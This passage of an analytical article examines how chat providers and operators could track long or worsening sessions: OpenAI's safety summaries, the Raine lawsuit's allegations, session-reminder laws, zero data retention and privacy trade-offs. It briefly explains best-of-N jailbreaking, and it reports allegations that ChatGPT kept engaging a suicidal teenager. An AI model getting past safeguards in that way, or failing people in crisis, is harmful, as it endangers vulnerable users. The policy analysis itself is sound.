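In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone follows Adler's advice and leaves a long session for a new chat, a summary can carry an earlier warning into it.

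OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but the reported gains limit how high they could have been. If the share of safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by half, it was at most two thirds beforehand, because the new share can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI means 50 percentage points, the earlier share was at most half. Both limits are far below the 95% reported in October, so the two tests must have differed greatly in difficulty or in what they counted as success. Neither test shows how often ChatGPT responds safely in real long chats.

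The summaries can also be wrong. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small error may do little harm if it only makes the model more careful, but it would matter more if OpenAI used the summary to decide whether to contact someone.

OpenAI limited this work to self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out much of what a detector of worsening sessions looks for. In one example from its August 2025 post, someone who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might reinforce the belief, and that it was working on an update to fix this. OpenAI didn't say in its May 2026 post whether a safety summary would record such a message.

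### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

A lawsuit against OpenAI contains the most detailed public claims about what a chat provider recorded during a user's decline. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, blame the company for his death. The figures that follow are allegations from their *First Amended Complaint*.

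The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time. It says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March, according to the complaint, Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. It alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

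If these figures are right, OpenAI had both a length signal and a trajectory signal from its own clock and classifier. A rule limited to messages above 90% confidence would have matched 23 in about seven months of use. A weekly count of all flagged messages would have shown a roughly eightfold rise.

The choice of measure matters as much as the stored data. The complaint also says that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, "a few dozen" is about 36, and he wrote about as much in December as in January, then flagged messages made up about 1% of the total in both December and April. A detector that tracked the number of flagged messages would have found a steep rise that one tracking their share might have missed. The share is the more stable measure when the history has been shortened, but it can hide a growing problem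 if the person is also writing far more.

The last image Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his suicide, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint contrasts this score with the months of earlier conversations that OpenAI held. A classifier that judges one image at a time can't use that context, even if the company stores it. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote in general terms that its systems sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how severe it was.

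OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said in a November 2025 court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It based its defence on a "full reading of his chat history", so both sides rely on the stored conversations. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT responded to many of the warnings, and the dispute is partly about whether telling him to seek help was enough.

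The case is still in progress, and the complaint's figures remain unproven. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other lawsuits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

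An API provider with ordinary retention periods might have missed such a slow change. On April 11, the day Adam died, a 30-day record would have reached back to March 12 and a 55-day record to February 15. Neither would have included December, when flags were allegedly rare. The provider could have found a high weekly count but not the full rise. Storing each user's weekly flag count would be enough to fix this, without keeping the conversations.

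### Sessions spread over accounts and services

Each of these records belongs to one account, but a person can have several accounts. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ruled that it should stay blocked (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Blocking an account doesn't by itself stop its owner from opening another or using a different company's chatbot.

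A distressed person may switch accounts without trying to avoid detection. They might use a work account during the day and a personal one at night, or use ChatGPT without logging in. Conversely, if two family members share an account and one writes in the evening and the other after midnight, the record can look like one person who hasn't slept.

Using several apps splits the session further, even if they all run on the same provider's models, because each operator chooses its own user identifiers. Two operators that hash the same email address in the same way will send OpenAI the same string, but the strings won't match if one operator hashes a username instead. None of the documentation cited here says that OpenAI connects users across operators.

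Suppose the person had spread the five-hour session over three services. They talk to ChatGPT from 20:00 to 22:00, then to a companionship app that runs on Claude until 23:30, and finally to an open-weight model on their own laptop until 01:00. OpenAI can record two hours and Anthropic an hour and a half, so a rule that suggests a break after three hours would never take effect. If the person mentions not having slept only to the companionship app, OpenAI has no record of it, however well it stores its own chats. Neither company receives anything the person writes to the model on the laptop.

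## Who should keep the session record, and what does it cost in privacy?

The operator, the provider and the person's own device could each keep a session record, but each record would contain different information and create different privacy risks. For example, if someone used three companies' services on one laptop in an evening, a record on the laptop could cover all three, while each company could record only the use of its own service.

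### What each already knows

| | Operator | Provider | The person's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| When messages are sent | Yes | Yes, when each request arrives | Yes |
| Who is writing | The account that logged in | A label from the operator, if there is one | Whoever unlocked the device |
| Use of other chat apps | No | Only if they use the same provider and the labels match | Yes, on that device |
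| Can show a reminder | Yes, at any time | Only in a reply, or through the operator | Yes, at any time |

The login lets an operator follow someone who moves from a phone to a laptop mid-conversation. The operator also controls the screen, so it can show a reminder while the person is still reading the last reply. A company that runs its own chat app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both operator and provider.

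Phones already measure how long each app is open. The same method could track time spent in every chat app on a device without sharing the data with any company, and a small model on the device could score messages for distress. But the person can turn such a feature off or pick up another device, and a controlling partner who can unlock the phone could read the record. If the record never leaves the device, it also can't be used to alert anyone else who could help.

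Providers leave much of this work to operators. Anthropic tells organisations whose products serve minors that they are "best situated" to understand how their users interact with those products, and suggests age checks and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends generally requiring users to register and log in. This saves the providers work, but it also gives the job to the operators, who have most of the information.

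### User identifiers and who vouches for them

Anthropic's user ID field works like OpenAI's safety identifier: it is optional, and it holds a string that the operator chooses.

Anthropic's newer user profiles can hold more, including a customer's country, account status, sign-up date and hashed email address. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes these details "as the platform states them", so the operator vouches for all of them. A profile can also represent a company that the operator resells access to, in which case thousands of people may share it.

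Poor identifiers can make a session look too short or far too long. OpenAI lets operators send a session ID for people who try an app without logging in, but someone who comes back ten minutes later with a new session ID looks like a new person. OpenRouter warns that requests without an identifier share one account-level identity when they reach the provider. A busy app may never go half an hour without a message, so a detector that ends sessions after half an hour of inactivity could mistake weeks of messages from many people for one person's session.

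Hashing an email address gives limited protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. At ten million guesses a second, trying a billion addresses takes 100 seconds. The operator can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation:

identifier = hash(secret key, email address).

Two operators with different keys will then send different identifiers for the same person. This protects the person's privacy, but the provider can't link the parts of a session that moves from one operator's app to another's.

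So far, these identifiers have mainly been used to stop misuse. When OpenAI blocks an identifier, all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail, and OpenAI can't currently unblock it. The company uses such restrictions for suspicious biology and chemistry requests. Blocking would be a poor response to someone in distress, who might lose access to the app in the middle of a crisis.

### Laws that require a session clock

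Some laws already require operators to know roughly how long a person has been chatting. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both when an interaction starts and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice isn't required more than once a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that the requirement covers both adults and minors.

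California's SB 243 also sets a three-hour interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The notice must tell them to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required a recurring notice for every user. Under the final version, an operator that doesn't know a user's age doesn't have to send the reminder, which gives it a reason not to find out. Checking everyone's age would close that gap, but the operator would have to collect more personal information than a timer needs.

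China's rules cover "emotional interaction services", according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Five government agencies published the final measures on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Earlier that month, Mayer Brown (2026) described a duty to prompt users to take a break after two consecutive hours, but the final measures may set a different interval.

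| Law | When the notice is due | Who receives it | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | At the start, then at least every three hours | All users of AI companions | The operator | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | At least every three hours | Users known to be minors | The operator | In force |
| China, Interim Measures | After two consecutive hours, in the version before the final text | Users of human-like AI services | The company offering the service | In force since July 15, 2026 |

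New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under the state's AI companion law, but users can't sue under it (Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

A per-request detector can't determine when these notices are due. Suppose a 15-year-old in California starts talking to a companion chatbot at 20:00 and opens a new chat at 23:00. A reminder is due, but the new request looks like one from a teenager who has just opened the app. The detector could add a reminder to every reply, which might satisfy a rule that requires one "at least every three hours", but people would soon stop reading them.

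An operator can meet the duty with three stored times: the start of the session, the latest message and the latest notice. Each time a message arrives, its server does the following:

1. If the latest message is more than 30 minutes old, or there isn't one, the server starts a new session.
2. If three hours have passed since the session began or since the latest notice, the app shows a notice and the server records the time.
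3. The server replaces the time of the latest message with the current time.

In the original five-hour example, where the person used one app throughout, the notice would appear at about 23:00 if they never paused for more than 30 minutes. The abandoned branch, the regenerated replies and the shortened history would not change that time, because the server never reads the text.

The 30-minute limit is the weak point. Someone could chat for two hours and 50 minutes, take a 35-minute dinner break and chat for another two hours and 50 minutes without getting a reminder. New York's section 1702 doesn't say how long a pause must be to end an interaction, so a cautious operator might keep the timer running during such a break.

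A provider with a reliable identifier could run the same three steps using its own clock. It would still have to either rely on the app to display the notice or include it in the model's reply.

### What zero data retention prevents

Zero data retention conflicts with session monitoring that compares messages, because the provider discards each message before the next arrives. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems OpenAI already ran for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually.

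On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

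Many businesses objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed systems that look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps control of the text.

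With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk they find. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026 and planned to start rolling it out more widely in September. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

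In Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there and send any flags to the customer (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Eligible organisations can now use Anthropic's most capable models this way without the usual 30-day retention.

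Both systems show that monitoring across requests doesn't require the provider to hold the text. Both companies' announcements discuss misuse such as cyberattacks, and OpenAI's also mentions AI agents that exceed their authority, but neither mentions long sessions or distressed users. Sending flags to the customer makes sense for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, but it would help users less on a companionship app whose operator ignores warnings.

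Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. If its automated systems flag a chat, it may keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Flagged chats alone would be a poor basis for judging whether someone is getting worse, because they leave out the calmer messages that came before. Classifier results for every message could show the change without the text, if Anthropic keeps the low scores too and can tell which scores belong to the same person.

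Even short-lived memory may violate a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic's message threads feature holds a conversation in encrypted memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. The feature isn't eligible for zero data retention, even though Anthropic never writes the contents to permanent storage. Prompt caching is eligible, although it also temporarily keeps intermediate results and hashes in memory. A provider that wanted to add a session counter would therefore have to agree with its customers on whether it's allowed.

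### Should the provider keep a record as well?

A small companionship app may have no safety staff, and it may earn more when people stay longer. If the API provider kept the session record, the app's users could get the same protection as those of a well-run app. The provider could also protect the users of thousands of apps by improving one detector.

But a careless operator is also likely to be careless about identifiers. It may send none, or the same one for everybody, which would make the provider's record useless for the people it was meant to protect. The provider could make identifiers compulsory, but it would still depend on the operator to assign them correctly. A simpler remedy would be to require consumer apps to run a session timer and check with test accounts that the reminders appear. This would protect users without giving the provider any new information about them. It wouldn't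 detect worsening distress, though. The case for some provider involvement is stronger there, because the provider already runs classifiers that a small operator couldn't build.

Providers aren't neutral about session length either. They charge by the token, so long sessions bring in money for them too.

The main argument against a provider-side record is that it could link a person's activity across different apps. The same teenager may use a counselling app, a companion and a homework helper that all run on one company's models. If the provider linked the records, a single breach or court order could expose the teenager's behaviour in all three, whereas a breach at one operator would expose only one app. A large provider probably has better security than a small operator, so a breach may be less likely, but it would affect many more people.

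Many providers already keep ordinary customers' API logs, including any sensitive text, for about 30 days. A session record would also link scattered requests to one person and may attach a judgement about their mental health. People who know this may be less willing to tell a chatbot that they feel suicidal, which would leave any detector with less to find.

Governments could also use session records for surveillance. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists a user identification requirement in Article 12 of China's rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the measures' stated aims include safeguarding national security as well as protecting individuals. A service can send break reminders without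 knowing anyone's legal identity, because a random number on the user's phone is enough to show that the person writing now is the one who was writing an hour ago.

Business customers' objections are often contractual. They told Anthropic that adding another company to those trusted with their data means notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. A provider could avoid much of this by monitoring sessions only in apps where members of the public chat with a model. A bank that uses Claude to check its code, for example, gains little from a record of its programmers' changing moods.

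Technology can reduce the need to trust the provider. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali of OpenAI, discusses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a machine, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. With both, a provider could scan conversations while making it very hard for its own staff to read them. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Appeals are especially awkward in wellbeing cases. If a system wrongly marks someone as suicidal and no reviewer can read the conversation, the person may have to hand over their most private messages to correct the mistake.

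### How much data does each purpose need?

The answer to who should keep the record depends on what it is for, since most purposes need much less than the full conversation.

| Purpose | Least data needed | Who could keep it | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind someone to take a break | Start time, latest message time, latest notice time | Operator or device | When they were chatting |
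| Notice that they went back to an earlier turn | Session number and turn counter | Operator or provider | How many turns they had |
| Notice that they are getting worse | Dated risk scores | Operator, or provider with a reliable identifier | A judgement about their state of mind |
| Review an alarm or decide whether to contact someone | The relevant text | Operator | What they wrote |

Even session start times can be revealing. A record of someone opening a companionship app at 3 a.m. every day for a month suggests that they are lonely or can't sleep. But the reminder uses only the current session's start time, so the operator can avoid building up such a record by deleting each start time when the session ends.

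Risk scores take up almost no space, but they may be more sensitive than most of the messages behind them. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a suicide scene, and the classifier gives the request a score of 0.9. If the operator deletes the text and keeps the score, a reviewer a month later cannot tell the novelist from someone in crisis. Scores also become hard to compare when the provider updates its classifier, because nobody can score the deleted messages again. An operator could limit both problems by recording the classifier's version with each score and deleting scores after a few weeks, but it would then miss changes that develop over a longer period.

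An operator can store moderation scores so that the provider doesn't have to. OpenAI lets operators request these scores along with a reply, so an operator can save each one alongside the session timer and look for a trend. The provider runs the classifier and can then delete the request, while the operator keeps the scores and handles the login. This suits a careful operator with modest resources. A careless operator can discard the scores, so a provider worried about such apps would have to require monitoring in its terms or keep the scores itself.

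Only alarm review needs the text, because the reviewer has to understand what happened before phoning a relative or calling an ambulance. The operator often already has the conversation, since its app displays it, and is more likely than the provider to know how to reach the user. The operator could keep the messages around an alarm for the reviewer and delete the rest on its normal schedule, but the reviewer would then know less about what led up to the alarm.

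Regulators need less than any of these. California requires companion chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without any personal information about users (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). An operator can produce that figure by keeping a running count of the times its app shows someone a helpline.
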